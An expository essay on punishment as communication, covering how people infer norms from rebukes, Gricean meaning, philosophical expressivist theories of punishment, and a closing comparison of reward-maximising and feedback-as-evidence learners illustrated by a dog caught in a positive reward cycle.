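# Punishment as Communication and How Agents Infer Norms from Corrections

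## What it means for punishment to communicate

Punishment is something unpleasant that someone deliberately imposes on another person for an act they consider wrong or forbidden. Parents, employers and courts all use it. The simplest explanation of how it changes behaviour is that it makes the act less attractive. Philosophers since the 1960s, and psychologists and computer scientists more recently, have developed a different explanation, in which people treat a punishment as information. They infer from it that the act breaks a rule, how serious the breach is, and what kind of person the punisher is.

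Suppose a woman in her second week at an architects' office emails a client to settle the date of a site visit. Her manager sharply tells her not to do that again, and the man at the next desk overhears. No handbook forbids such emails. She learns that she will be scolded if she repeats the act. If she thinks the manager knows the office's norms, she also learns that people there consider what she did unacceptable, though she may not know whether the problem was writing to a client at all or doing so without copying in a senior colleague. The man learns much the same without being scolded himself. Two other colleagues, who already think the manager picks on newcomers, remember that nobody objected when a senior architect sent the same kind of email last month, so they take the rebuke as evidence about the manager rather than about the office's norms for email.

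### Norms, punishments, sanctions and corrections

If the manager is to be believed, the new employee encountered a norm, which is a standard, shared in a group, that classes actions as acceptable or unacceptable and that members uphold by their reactions. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes as norms both the rules against theft and promise-breaking and the rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation. Norms don't have to be written down. A newcomer has to notice that a rule applies and then infer which rule it is, and children do much of this without deliberate teaching. Norms can also be unfair or silly. When the employee wonders whether her email was wrong, she is asking what the office forbids, and the answer won't tell her whether the office is right to forbid it.

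Some definitions of punishment settle by stipulation questions that should be settled by evidence. *Legal Punishment* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes legal punishment as something an authority imposes on a supposed offender for a supposed crime, intending it to be both burdensome and condemnatory. The intention to burden distinguishes punishment from taxation, because a state that could raise the same money without burdening anyone would do so, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* explains. The condemnation distinguishes it from mere penalties such as parking tickets, but including it in the definition makes it true by definition that punishment expresses disapproval. Behaviourist psychology defines punishment as any consequence that makes a behaviour less frequent, so a punishment that fails to discourage is a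 contradiction in terms. A plainer definition, a burden deliberately imposed in response to an act taken to be wrong or forbidden, leaves open whether punishment expresses disapproval and whether it discourages. This is close to the definition that Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025) use in their experiments in *What people learn from punishment*.

A sanction is any response, material or symbolic, that shows social approval or disapproval. The reference entry *Norms* gives bonuses and fines as examples of material sanctions, and expressions of approval or disapproval as examples of symbolic ones. A correction is a response that marks a learner's action as wrong or replaces it with a better one. For example, a piano teacher who moves a pupil's finger to the right key corrects the pupil without punishing them. These categories can overlap, as in the manager's rebuke, which is both a sanction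 and a correction, and also a light punishment if he meant it to sting. The manager is the punisher (some papers say "the authority"), the new employee is the target, and anyone who sees or hears about the episode is an observer.

### Four claims about one rebuke

Four claims about such an episode are often conflated: that the rebuke gives people an incentive, that it expresses disapproval, that the manager means them to understand it as a message, and that it reveals something about him. All four are probably true of the scene in the office, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

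The incentive works without disapproval. Someone who would gain *b* from an act, and who expects a punishment of severity *c* with probability *p*, has reason to refrain when *p* × *c* is greater than *b*. A parking ticket can work this way. If the city wanted only to ration the spaces, a driver who treats the ticket as the price of a convenient space has understood it correctly. But when nobody is watching, *p* falls towards zero, and so does the reason to refrain. Radkani and colleagues argue that communicating norms is an efficient way to change behaviour because people who have internalised a norm are likely to keep to it even when punishment is improbable. The two accounts therefore make different predictions about what the employee will do when the manager is away.

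Punishment can express disapproval without serving as an incentive. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* reports experiments in which people could spend their own money to reduce the earnings of a player who had returned an unfair share to someone else. In one condition, the player would never learn of the punishment, so it could not deter or teach. Participants still punished unfair players more than fair ones. The result doesn't show whether they were expressing disapproval or simply wanted the player to have less, but they were not creating an incentive for future conduct.

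The same experiments bear on whether punishers intend to be understood. Participants punished more often and more heavily when the target would find out, even when the material damage was the same. They could have been trying to get a norm across or to make the target feel bad, and the researchers acknowledge the second explanation.

Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2022), in *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, distinguish what a punishment reveals about the punisher from what it communicates about the offence. The manager's critics drew their conclusion without his help and against his wishes. The targets of punishment also draw conclusions about the punisher. According to the motive-attribution framework that *Severity over source* takes up, people try to explain why someone chose to punish them, and their response depends on the explanation they settle on.

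### Expressing and communicating

A person can express an attitude without an audience, but communication requires one. Wringe (2017), in *Rethinking Expressive Theories of Punishment*, gives the example of someone who writes in a secret diary and carefully hides it. Someone who found the diary would understand it, but the writer is not addressing a reader.

The classic account of what it takes to mean something comes from the philosopher Grice (1957), in *Meaning*. A person must intend an audience to believe something and intend the audience to recognise that intention, and the recognition must help to produce the belief. Grice arrived at these conditions by finding cases that defeat weaker ones. A man who leaves B's handkerchief at the scene of a murder intends the detective to suspect B, but he does not mean that B did it, because he does not intend the detective to recognise his intention.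 Herod, presenting Salome with the head of John the Baptist, wants her to believe that John is dead and no doubt wants her to see that he wants this. However, the head convinces her by itself, so her recognition of his intention does not help to produce the belief. Showing a husband a photograph of his wife with another man fails for the same reason, since the photograph would have roused his suspicions if he had come across it by accident. Drawing him a picture of the scene meets the conditions, because the picture tends to persuade him only if he takes the artist to be informing him and not doodling.

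Some of Grice's other examples are close to punishments. An examiner who fails a candidate out of spite may want him to feel humiliated and to know that this was the intention, but the failing means nothing in Grice's sense, because the mark hurts whether or not the candidate detects the spite. Pointedly ignoring an acquaintance in the street is different, since one can expect it to hurt only if he sees that it was deliberate. Grice also wrote that if his college stopped his salary altogether, he would accuse it of ruining him, but if it took off half a crown, he might accuse it of insulting him. With sums in between, he might not know what to say.

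Most real punishments work partly by imposing a loss and partly by sending a message. A month's suspension without pay affects an employee through the lost wages, which she will miss whatever she believes about her employer's intentions. It also affects her through her employer's disapproval, but the suspension communicates that disapproval only if she thinks it was meant to. The size of the loss doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the loss and how much from the message.

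In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) found support for the idea that people see a movement as communicative when it evidently has no other use, as with repetitive gestures. They studied bodily movements, not punishments. If the principle carries over, a rebuke should be easier to recognise as a message than a fine, because a fine also brings in money.

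Understanding a message does not require accepting it. The new employee may grasp what the manager meant and still think the rule about clients is absurd. On Wringe's account, the sender must have reason to think that the recipient can understand the message, but the recipient need not agree with it. Philosophers use the word "communicative" in narrower ways. Wringe keeps it for messages to the offender and calls messages to society "denunciatory". The legal philosopher Duff (2024), in *Communicative Theory*, uses "communication" to mean a two-way, rational process in which the offender also has something to convey. Psychologists generally use the word more loosely, for what either a target or an observer learns, so their usage includes the man at the next desk in the audience.

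Much of what people learn from punishment does not depend on anyone intending to teach it. Grice distinguished the meaning of utterances from natural meaning, as when spots mean measles. A manager's involuntary frown is a natural sign that he is displeased. If he frowns deliberately to show an employee his displeasure, the frown is a message, and it informs her only if she thinks he means to convey displeasure. If spots mean measles, the patient has measles, but a message can be false. A bus conductor can ring the bell that means "full" when the bus is half empty, and a manager who wants to look strict can rebuke an act he privately thinks harmless.

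An informative signal, then, is anything an observer can learn from, intended or not. *Crime Because Punishment?* presents evidence that learning about a punishment can change how harmful people judge the original act to have been. A judge who chose a sentence with only the defendant in mind may well change how harmful newspaper readers think the crime was.

### How much one rebuke should change a belief

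Bayes' rule states how strongly a piece of evidence should move a belief. It starts from the prior, the probability that an observer gives to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and yields the posterior, the probability afterwards. For the hypothesis that an act is wrong by the office's norms, and the evidence of a rebuke, the rule is:

P(wrong | rebuke) = P(rebuke | wrong) × P(wrong) ÷ P(rebuke)

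The vertical bar means "given". Suppose the man at the next desk thinks the email is as likely to be wrong as not, so his prior is 0.5. He also thinks the manager is fair, meaning that the manager rebukes 90% of wrong acts and 10% of harmless ones. The overall chance of a rebuke is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the posterior is 0.45 ÷ 0.5 = 0.9. In a hundred such acts, the 50 wrong ones draw 45 rebukes and the 50 harmless ones draw 5, so 45 of the 50 rebukes are for wrong acts.

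The strength of a rebuke as evidence that an act was wrong depends on the ratio of 90 to 10. A lax manager who rebuked only 9% of wrong acts and 1% of harmless ones would be just as convincing when he did speak up, because the ratio is still nine to one. But his silence would be very weak evidence that an act was harmless. If he saw the email and let it pass, the probability that it was wrong would fall only from 0.5 to about 0.48, whereas the stricter manager's silence would lower it to 0.1.

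This result depends on the assumption that the manager is fair. The critics believe that he rebukes newcomers nine times out of ten whatever they do. For them the ratio is 90 to 90, so the rebuke doesn't change the probability that the email was wrong. They reasoned as correctly as their colleague, who saw the same rebuke. Radkani and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in a study of invented acts in invented societies. Punishment changed participants' views of an unfamiliar act considerably when the authority was described as caring about justice, and much less when it was described as not particularly caring. A realistic observer is unsure about both the act and the punisher's motives, and has to revise both beliefs together. The calculation above leaves out this joint revision.

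The calculation also does not depend on whether the manager meant to communicate. An involuntary wince that followed 90% of wrong acts and 10% of harmless ones would support the same conclusion.

### Whether it works and whether it is right

Whether punishment works as a message depends on whether people read punishments as messages, whether they infer the right norm, and whether they then behave differently. These are descriptive questions, and evidence on one does not necessarily settle another. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect harmless but communicative punishments to be as effective as harmful ones, though this expectation could be mistaken.

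Whether punishment sends a message is a descriptive question, and answering it does not settle the moral question of whether the message justifies the punishment. Ryu and Sewell (2025) note in *Punishing to Send a Message* that some philosophers who call punishment expressive are only describing what punishment is, while others make the expression a crucial step in defending it. Engen (2014) observes in *Communication, Expression, and the Justification of Punishment* that hardened criminals are among those most likely to ignore or misunderstand the message, yet most people think them proper targets of punishment. If that intuition is sound, punishment can be justified even where it fails to communicate. Punishment can also communicate successfully and still be open to moral objection. The rebuke in the architects' office may have taught the new employee the rule in five seconds, but she can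 still fairly complain that nobody had told her of it and that a quiet word would have taught her just as well.

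## Philosophical theories of punishment as a message

The main objection to justifying punishment as a message is that a quiet word would have taught the lesson just as well. A judge who sends a burglar to prison tells him and everyone else that burglary is wrong, but she could tell them so from the bench and let him go home. Defenders of punishment have to explain what prison adds, and their answers depend on why they value the message. In *Punishment as Language*, Primoratz (1989) distinguishes philosophers who value it for its effects, such as a better-behaved public, from those who hold that condemning a wrong is the right response whatever its effects. He calls these views extrinsic and intrinsic expressionism. Later writers mostly use "expressivism" for any view in which the message plays a crucial part in justifying punishment.

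### Senders, audiences and contents

| Theory | Sender | Audience | Content | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg (1965) | The authority, or the people in whose name it acts | Mainly the public | Resentment of the act and a judgment that it was wrong | To disown the crime and uphold the law |
| Nozick (1981) | Whoever imposes the penalty | The offender | How wrong the act was | To give the right values some hold on the offender's life |
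| Hampton (1984) | The state | The offender, then the public | The act is forbidden because it is wrong | Moral learning, and so less crime |
| Hampton (from 1988) | The victim, usually through the state | The community | The victim is worth as much as the offender | To deny the offender's claim to be superior |
| Von Hirsch (1993) | The state | The offender, the victim and the public | How much blame the act deserves | Recognition of the wrong, plus a self-interested reason to obey |
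| Duff (2001) | The political community | The offender, who can answer | The act was a wrong that calls for repentance | Repentance, reform and reconciliation |
| Wringe (2016) | The state | Society | Condemnation of what the offender did | To denounce the wrong publicly |

In "The Expressive Function of Punishment", Joel Feinberg argued that punishment conventionally expresses condemnation, and that the definition most philosophers then used left this out. They defined punishment as hard treatment, meaning a burden or suffering, that an authority imposes on someone for breaking a rule. Because it omits condemnation, that definition also covers parking tickets. The condemnation matters to the person punished. Primoratz, discussing the Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen, asks whether a thief who fears six months in jail would be equally afraid of an illness that deprived him of the same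 freedom and money.

Feinberg's account describes punishment without defending it. Primoratz lists four things that Feinberg thought a state could do only because punishment condemns. It can disown a crime, as when a government punishes a soldier who fired across a border. It can refuse to go along with a kind of conduct that its silence would seem to accept. It can show that a law on the books is really in force. And it can clear other people of suspicion. If a cashbox disappears from an office of ten, for example, convicting the thief absolves the other nine. According to Pomona College's *The Expressive Theory*, Feinberg also used the idea that punishment condemns to expose attempts to punish people without the usual legal protections, and to explain why people tolerate fines but not prison for those who were not at fault.

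Robert Nozick did offer a justification. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) he modelled retribution on Grice's account of meaning. In slightly condensed form, a penalty is retribution on his account when:

1. someone believes that an act was wrong to a certain degree;
2. that person imposes a penalty on whoever did it, and sets the size of the penalty by the degree of wrongness;
3. the punisher does this because of the act, and because the act was wrong;
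4. the punisher intends the offender to know these reasons, and to know that the penalty comes from someone who meant it to fit the wrong;
5. the punisher intends the offender to recognise all these intentions.

The deserved penalty is *r* × *H*, where *H* is how wrong the act was and *r*, between 0 and 1, is how responsible the offender was for it. An employer who discovers that a bookkeeper is stealing and quietly cuts her bonus by the deserved amount meets the first three conditions but not the last two. Most retributivists, who justify punishment as what wrongdoers deserve, would not mind much whether she understood. *Nozick's Revenge* (2009) identifies Nozick as one of the few who insist that how the offender understands the penalty matters, though he does not require the penalty to do any good. He hoped that offenders would come to see their acts as wrong. Even if they did not, he thought,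 punishment would give the right values some effect on the life of a person who had ignored them.

Jean Hampton argued in "The Moral Education Theory of Punishment" (1984) that the whole point of punishment is the good it does. She compared it to an electric fence. An animal learns only where the shock is, but a person can ask why somebody put a fence there and conclude that the ground beyond it is off limits because going there is wrong. She described punishment as "an attempt, by someone who cares, to improve a wayward person". Within a few years she had given up the theory as a complete justification for punishment. Dagger (2011), in *Jean Hampton's Theory of Punishment*, explains that Feinberg had persuaded her that too many criminals would not learn the lesson, and that she had come to think a theory centred on improving the offender neglected the victim.

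Hampton's later theory holds that a criminal who uses another person for his own purposes treats himself as worth more than his victim. Punishment defeats him and so denies that claim. It has to be severe enough to deny the claim fully, but not so severe that it places the victim above the offender. The theory fits assault better than tax evasion, which has no obvious victim. Hampton replied that tax evaders act as if they were worth more than the people whose honesty they rely on. Dagger agrees, but argues that this reply brings her close to a theory she rejected, Herbert Morris's view that criminals take an unfair advantage over everyone who shows self-restraint.

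Antony Duff and Andrew von Hirsch both treat the offender as someone who can understand reasons. Duff's *Punishment, Communication, and Community* (2001) presents punishment as one side of a conversation in which the community tries to persuade the offender to repent, reform, and make peace with those he has wronged. Von Hirsch's *Censure and Sanctions* (1993) emphasizes blame, through which the state acknowledges that the victim suffered through another person's fault and not by accident. He adds that people who know they should obey the law can still be tempted to break it, and that the unpleasantness of punishment gives them a further reason not to.

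In *An Expressive Theory of Punishment* (2016), Bill Wringe argues that the message of punishment is addressed to society, and that how the offender understands it is secondary. Ryu and Sewell interpret his argument as resting on the state's reasons to denounce the wrong, so a punishment can succeed as a denunciation even if the offender learns nothing from it.

### Why hard treatment and not words?

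In 1963, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that people normally express moral condemnation in words, and asked why, if denunciation is the aim, a solemn public statement would not be the best way to achieve it. Calling the suffering a side effect of the message may not answer him. In *The Nature of Punishment Revisited*, Hanna (2019) argues against Wringe that nobody punishes without aiming to harm. If that is right, the harm is not a side effect and needs its own justification.

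One answer is that hard treatment happens to be our symbol for condemnation. Feinberg compared it to drinking champagne at a celebration or wearing black to a funeral. Skillen (1980), in *How to Say Things with Walls*, thinks the comparison understates the connection, because losing years of liberty is hostile treatment under any custom, while black is neutral until a custom gives it a meaning. This makes the symbol less arbitrary but not more acceptable, just as hitting someone isn't made acceptable by being a natural way to show anger. Ryu and Sewell point out that if the link were only a custom, we ought urgently to change it so that a less harmful symbol could express condemnation.

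A better answer is that words alone do not seem serious enough. Von Hirsch gives the example of an academic department that has to withdraw some of a colleague's privileges to show its disapproval of a grave lapse, because a verbal reprimand will not convey it. Primoratz adds that if a state with police and prisons answered robbery only with statements, victims and everyone else would conclude that it did not take their rights seriously. This argument is convincing, but it shows only that the response must deprive the offender of something, which the department does without confining its colleague.

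Primoratz also argues that many criminals don't respond to moral language, so society must express its condemnation in terms of self-interest, which they are sure to understand. This argument is mistaken, because a burglar who learns that he will lose two years of his life for burglary may learn nothing about why it is wrong. If he stays honest only to avoid the penalty, the incentive account explains his behaviour without reference to any message.

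Duff justifies hard treatment as a form of penance. A serious wrong needs more than an apology, and an offender needs time to take in what he has done. Kłusek (2024) explains in *Status and Moral Education* that, on Duff's theory, the punishment must be burdensome enough to hold the offender's attention for a considerable time, and the suffering that counts is the pain of remorse. A judge's condemnation would not be enough, since nobody comes to terms with having committed a violent assault in the few minutes it takes to hear it condemned. But people normally take on penance voluntarily, whereas the state imposes punishment. Duff replies that the state forces offenders to hear the message but leaves them free to remain unpersuaded. This protects the offender's conscience but leaves a problem for the theory, because an offender who remains unpersuaded can serve five years without doing penance.

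Von Hirsch accepts that the message alone cannot justify hard treatment, and uses deterrence to justify it. Blame gives people a moral reason to obey, and the penalty adds a prudential one for when the moral reason is not enough. This easily explains why punishment involves more than words, since the threat of blame alone would not deter many thieves. But it is hard to keep deterrence secondary. Suppose that three months in prison conveys exactly the blame a theft deserves, but that only a year would deter most thieves. The state must then either exaggerate the blame or accept little deterrence. Duff worries that a threat strong enough to work would drown out the moral appeal. Ryu and Sewell make the related objection that anyone who chooses prison over words in order to prevent crime is justifying prison by crime prevention, so their theory becomes a form of consequentialism, the view that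 punishment is justified by its good results.

Their own answer borrows from biology. A peacock's large tail is a believable sign of health because only a strong, healthy bird can carry it. Ryu and Sewell suggest that hard treatment makes the state's condemnation believable in the same way. One objection is that the burden falls on the prisoner, not the state. They reply that the state is burdened too, because imprisonment costs a great deal of money, commits the state to fair trials and to looking after the prisoner, and exposes it to the moral risk of doing something terrible without good enough reason. A state that accepts all this must think the broken law important. They doubt that large payments to victims could replace punishment, because these would encourage fraud and might seem to put a price on the wrong.

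The analogy is weaker than it looks. The tail is a reliable sign because weak birds cannot sustain it. For punishment to be a reliable sign in the same way, it would have to be harder for governments that care little about the values behind the law than for governments that care a lot. The moral burden seems to run the other way, since a government that does not mind hurting people gives up very little by hurting them. The financial and procedural burdens are real, but a state could take on many of them by investigating crimes thoroughly and trying them with great care, without imprisoning anyone afterwards. So the proposal gives a reason for a demanding public response to crime, but much less of a reason for one that makes the offender suffer.

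### Staged punishments

Theories that value the message for its effect on the public face a further problem, because the public responds to what it believes has happened. Jeremy Bentham wrote of deterrence that if hanging a man in effigy frightened people as much as hanging him in person, it would be folly or cruelty to hang the man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* describes a modern version, in which a serious offender who no longer poses any danger lives comfortably on a tropical island. In return, he must regularly report to a prison, where the authorities film him in prison clothes and post the videos online. Primoratz argues that extrinsic expressionists should approve of such arrangements, since the film would teach the public as much as a real sentence. They should also approve of convicting an innocent person if nobody would ever find out.

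Hampton's early theory offers two reasons against punishing an innocent person. She argued that the public would learn the wrong lesson from seeing him suffer, but this assumes that the public knows he is innocent. She also gave educating the criminal priority over educating the public. Primoratz objects that a theory mainly concerned with preventing crime cannot consistently put one known offender ahead of the many potential ones.

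An intrinsic expressionist can make the stronger reply that a judge who condemns a man she knows to be innocent is lying, and that a lie does not uphold the law even if everyone believes it. The same goes for the film of the prisoner who lives on an island. Wringe's view allows a similar reply, because a state can hardly communicate honestly with society while deceiving it about the sentence. The reply works, but it commits these philosophers to the view that a genuine condemnation justifies taking away a person's liberty even when nobody in the audience could tell it from a fake.

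### The repentant and the unreachable

Two hypothetical burglars committed similar crimes. One confessed the next morning, returned what he had taken and has been ashamed ever since. The other thinks that people who leave windows open deserve to be burgled, and nothing anyone says will change his mind.

Hampton's early theory has trouble with both the repentant burglar and the defiant one. The repentant burglar has already learned the lesson and the defiant one will not learn it, so punishing either can educate only the public. Critics focused in particular on defiant offenders, such as amoral risk-takers and revolutionary zealots, and Hampton conceded the point.

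Duff says the state must still punish the repentant burglar. As Kłusek explains, the seriousness of the crime determines the severity of the punishment, and later repentance or defiance doesn't change how serious the crime was. Duff can add that repentance for a grave wrong takes longer than a night, and that the punishment gives the burglar a public way of apologising. This is plausible in the first weeks after a crime, but less so for a man whom the police catch after he has spent twenty years making amends. He has already done what Duff wants punishment to prompt. Only the formal apology remains, and obtaining it seems a weak reason to send him to prison.

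Duff admits that we may have good evidence that an offender like the defiant burglar will never repent. But he argues that treating anyone as beyond redemption denies him the respect we owe to every moral agent, so we must keep trying to persuade him. Primoratz finds this otherworldly, and asks whether we really owe it to Klaus Barbie, the Gestapo chief in Lyon, to keep trying to reach the good in him. Even if Duff is right about respect, we can show it by continuing to reason with an offender, and it does not follow that we must imprison him while we do so.

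On Nozick's view, it matters whether the unreachable offender refuses the message or cannot understand it. The defiant burglar knows who put him in prison and why, so the punisher's intentions are fulfilled even though he rejects the verdict. But if an offender cannot grasp the idea of wrongness, a punisher who knows this can hardly intend him to recognise that his act was wrong. Punishing the repentant burglar satisfies Nozick's conditions, since he will understand the penalty better than most. However, his case raises a doubt about the purpose of those conditions, because the right values already influence his life.

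Von Hirsch's theory accounts for both burglars at the level of the whole system. Each committed a burglary that deserves a certain amount of blame, and the threat of punishment is addressed to people in general. The theory is harder to apply to one person, because the repentant burglar may need no extra reason to obey and the defiant one may hear only the threat.

Hampton's later theory and Wringe's theory do best, because neither needs the offender to learn anything. The defiant burglar's contempt for his victim still calls for an answer, and society can hear the denunciation whether or not he does. The repentant burglar is a slightly harder case. He has withdrawn his claim to be worth more than the victim, but he has not undone the act that expressed it, and Wringe's state may still have reason to denounce that act. But both theories use the offender to send a message to other people. He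 can fairly ask why he should lose two years of his life so that society may hear it. "Because you committed a burglary" is an adequate answer only if there is a further argument that burglars lose the right to object to being used this way.

### Ryu and Sewell against Kolber

Adam Kolber's *Punishment for the Greater Good* (2024) defends what he calls pure consequentialism, the view that officials should punish when doing so produces the best results. He compares it with standard retributivism, which holds that it is good in itself for wrongdoers to suffer in proportion to their wrongs. He asks which view better justifies imprisoning a particular person here and now. Ryu and Sewell think he left out the best candidate, expressivism. An expressivist need not value suffering for its own sake or depend on good results, because condemnation is a fitting response to what the offender did.

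They begin by applying Kolber's own question to his view. In their example, a country punishes about 100,000 people a year, including Ava, who hired a hit man. They doubt that letting her off would cause anyone to commit a crime, provided that the case gets little attention or the state explains why it is exceptional. Deterrence may therefore justify having a system of punishment without justifying Ava's sentence, whereas an expressivist can cite what she did as a reason for it.

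Ryu and Sewell conclude too quickly that an effect nobody can see is too small to matter. Suppose that abandoning all 100,000 punishments would lead to 50,000 extra crimes. The average punishment then prevents half a crime, even if most prevent none and nobody can tell which ones do. Kolber could justify Ava's sentence by this expected effect. To defeat this reply, Ryu and Sewell would need to show that an official can know that a particular punishment makes no difference, which officials sometimes can but usually cannot.

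Expressivist theories are more persuasive about proportion. Kolber observes that two equally guilty people serving equal sentences may suffer very differently, for instance because one of them is claustrophobic or used to luxury. Retributivists who measure punishment by suffering seem committed to releasing the rich prisoner earlier. Ryu and Sewell note that a consequentialist who counts suffering has the same difficulty. For an expressivist, the blame has to fit the crime, and the public judges the blame by the length of the sentence, not by how much the prisoner suffers. This answer works only if the message is meant for the community. If it is meant for the offender, as Duff holds, his experience of the sentence affects what he takes from it.

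The same reasoning should worry defenders of long sentences. If length conveys blame by comparison with other sentences, a state could halve every sentence without changing how they compare, and in time one year might convey as much blame as two years do now. Ryu and Sewell reply that existing practice already gives each sentence its meaning. That helps a judge decide what to impose today, but it gives legislators no reason to keep the present scale.

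Ryu and Sewell argue that punishing innocent people can never be fitting, however useful it is, because it represents them as guilty. Consequentialists can regret punishing an innocent person, but they can regret the suffering of the guilty in the same way. The falsehood does distinguish the two cases, but it seems too slight to be the whole difference, since an innocent woman who has spent ten years in prison will complain about the ten years before she complains about being misdescribed. Ryu and Sewell also allow that innocent people have a right not to be used to send a message, and that right probably explains more of the difference.

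Kolber's most unusual argument applies the criminal standard of proof to retributivism. Courts convict only when they are sure beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant did it, but a retributivist also has to be right about free will, desert, proportion and more. If there are nine such conditions, each independent and 95% likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold is about 63% (0.95 to the ninth power). Few people would convict anyone on those odds. Ryu and Sewell answer that the strict standard for facts makes a conviction believable and shows concern for the innocent, but that the state can't demand the same certainty about philosophy, because it could then never punish and so would fail in its duty to condemn wrongs. This explanation fits existing practice, but it assumes a duty to condemn by punishing, which is one of the things a doubter is unsure about.

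Kolber does not appear to have replied to Ryu and Sewell in print. Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), responding to Kolber's book, accepts its main criticisms of standard retributivism but argues that pure consequentialism has similar trouble with uncertainty and with ordinary moral intuitions. This supports the critical part of Ryu and Sewell's case but does not affect their expressivist argument.

### From psychology to justification

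Psychologists have tried to find out which of these theories best matches how ordinary people think. According to Kłusek, they first concluded that people's intuitions about punishment are closer to desert than to deterrence, and later that people want punishment to send a message. Eddy Nahmias and Eyal Aharoni then proposed in 2017 that Duff's theory might fit best. They gave participants different descriptions of a robbery and asked them to sentence the robber. Participants gave longer sentences if he had planned the robbery or had offended before, and shorter ones if he apologised, even insincerely.

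In a later study, Aharoni and colleagues told participants about offenders who had spent ten weeks in jail before trial. Some offenders had suffered there, for example by losing a job or developing an ulcer, and some had come to regret what they did, according to a jail therapist. On average, participants reduced their sentences after learning of either the suffering or the regret, but learning of both led to no further reduction, and most participants did not change their sentence at all.

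Kłusek argues that these results do not support Duff, and this is a good objection. Duff holds that repentance after the crime should not shorten the sentence, so participants who shortened it departed from his theory. An ulcer doesn't count on his view either, since remorse is the only suffering that matters to him. Kłusek thinks a combination of Hampton's two theories describes people better, because they want punishment to restore the victim's standing and they want the offender to learn.

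Even an accurate description of what people want from punishment would not show that the state is justified in providing it. Primoratz imagines a society where most people sincerely believe that interracial marriage is immoral and the law punishes couples for it. Those punishments would express the public's condemnation but would still be unjust. He concludes that expressivism can justify punishment only where the morality behind the law is basically sound, and a survey of that society's intuitions could not establish this.

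Psychology bears more directly on justification where a theory relies on a factual claim. Hampton's early theory fails if punishment does not teach people that crimes are wrong. Von Hirsch's theory depends on the threat of punishment adding something to the moral appeal. The claim that words alone sound half-hearted is also a prediction about how people react, and Sarin and colleagues' finding that people have faith in harmless punishments is some evidence against it. If a defender of prison says that nothing milder could convey the message, experiments could refute that claim.

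Intrinsic expressivists run much less risk of this kind because they do not justify the message by its results, but they must show that the value of expressing condemnation outweighs the drawbacks of punishing. Glasgow (2015), in *The Expressivist Theory of Punishment Defended*, answers three common objections to the view but acknowledges that this remains in question. Experiments can measure some of the drawbacks, such as what prison does to inmates and their families, but they cannot determine how much suffering it is worth imposing to condemn a wrong.

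## Treating punishment as a reward or as information

A mother scolds her son for drawing on the wall, and he stops. He may have learned that drawing on the wall gets him scolded or that it is wrong, and his behaviour fits both. When a lesson concerns a single choice, the incentive account and the communicative account predict the same thing. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) separated the two accounts by using lessons with several steps. When feedback correctly marks each step as right or wrong, a learner who only wants rewards can get more of them by never finishing the task.

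### Two learners

The researchers studied evaluative feedback, meaning rewards and punishments that a teacher gives to change what a learner does later. They described two learners that would respond to it differently. Both move around a small world. At each step, the learner is in some place, takes an action, gets feedback and ends up somewhere else. The feedback is a number from −1, for a mild electric shock, to +1, for a few treats. A policy specifies an action for every place the learner might be.

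A reward-maximising learner treats feedback as a quantity to collect. It works out the value, Q, of each action open to it:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = fₜ + max_π E_π[γfₜ₊₁ + γ²fₜ₊₂ + … | sₜ, aₜ]

Here sₜ is the place where the learner stands at step t, aₜ is the action it takes there, and fₜ is the feedback it gets immediately. The rest of the formula is the best it can expect afterwards. E_π is the average future feedback if it follows policy π from then on, and max_π means that it assumes it will follow the best policy. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. If γ is 0.9, a biscuit one step away counts for 0.9 of a biscuit now, and a biscuit two steps away for 0.81. In every place, the learner takes the action with the highest value.

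An action-signalling learner treats feedback as evidence of what the teacher wants. It tries to identify the teacher's target policy, π*:

P(π* | h) ∝ ∏ᵢ P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*) × P(π*)

The history h contains every place, action and piece of feedback so far. P(π*) is the learner's prior for the policy π*. P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*) is how likely the teacher would be to respond with fᵢ to action aᵢ in place sᵢ if π* were what she wanted, and ∏ᵢ multiplies these probabilities over all steps. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the learner calculates the right-hand side for every candidate policy and then scales the results to add up to 1. The man at the next desk used the same rule to interpret the manager's rebuke, except that here the hypotheses are whole policies. The learner then takes the action most likely to be right in each place.

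The learner also needs an assumption about how teachers give feedback. In the experiments, it assumed that the likelihood of feedback f was 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2f)) if the action was correct and 1 ÷ (1 + e^(2f)) if it was not. The ratio of these likelihoods is e^(2f), so each piece of feedback multiplies the odds that the action is correct by that amount. A full reward (f = 1) multiplies the odds by about 7.4, a half-strength punishment (f = −0.5) divides them by about 2.7, and silence (f = 0) leaves them unchanged.

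### The dog that never goes in

Suppose an owner wants her dog to walk from the gate to the doorstep and then into the house. She marks each step correctly, giving +1 for stepping forward to the doorstep, +1 for going inside, which ends the lesson, and −0.5 for stepping back to the gate.

For a reward-maximising dog at the gate with a discount of 0.9, going straight in is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. If the dog instead paces between the gate and the doorstep, each round trip brings 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Each trip counts for 0.81 of the one before, so pacing forever is worth 0.55 ÷ (1 − 0.81), or about 2.89. The dog therefore keeps pacing and never enters the house. Computer scientists call such a loop a positive reward cycle, because it returns the learner to where it began with a net gain.

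The owner can break the cycle by raising the penalty for stepping back. With a penalty of *p*, pacing is worth (1 − 0.9*p*) ÷ 0.19, which falls to 1.9, the value of going straight in, when *p* is 0.71, so the penalty must be greater than that. Alternatively, she can keep the penalty at 0.5 and cut the reward for stepping forward to less than about 0.77. A bigger reward for going in would also work, but it would have to exceed 2.1, and the largest reward she can give is 1. The problem doesn't arise if the dog is impatient enough. With a discount below about 0.82, the later reward for coming back up the path is worth too little to the dog to make up for the penalty.

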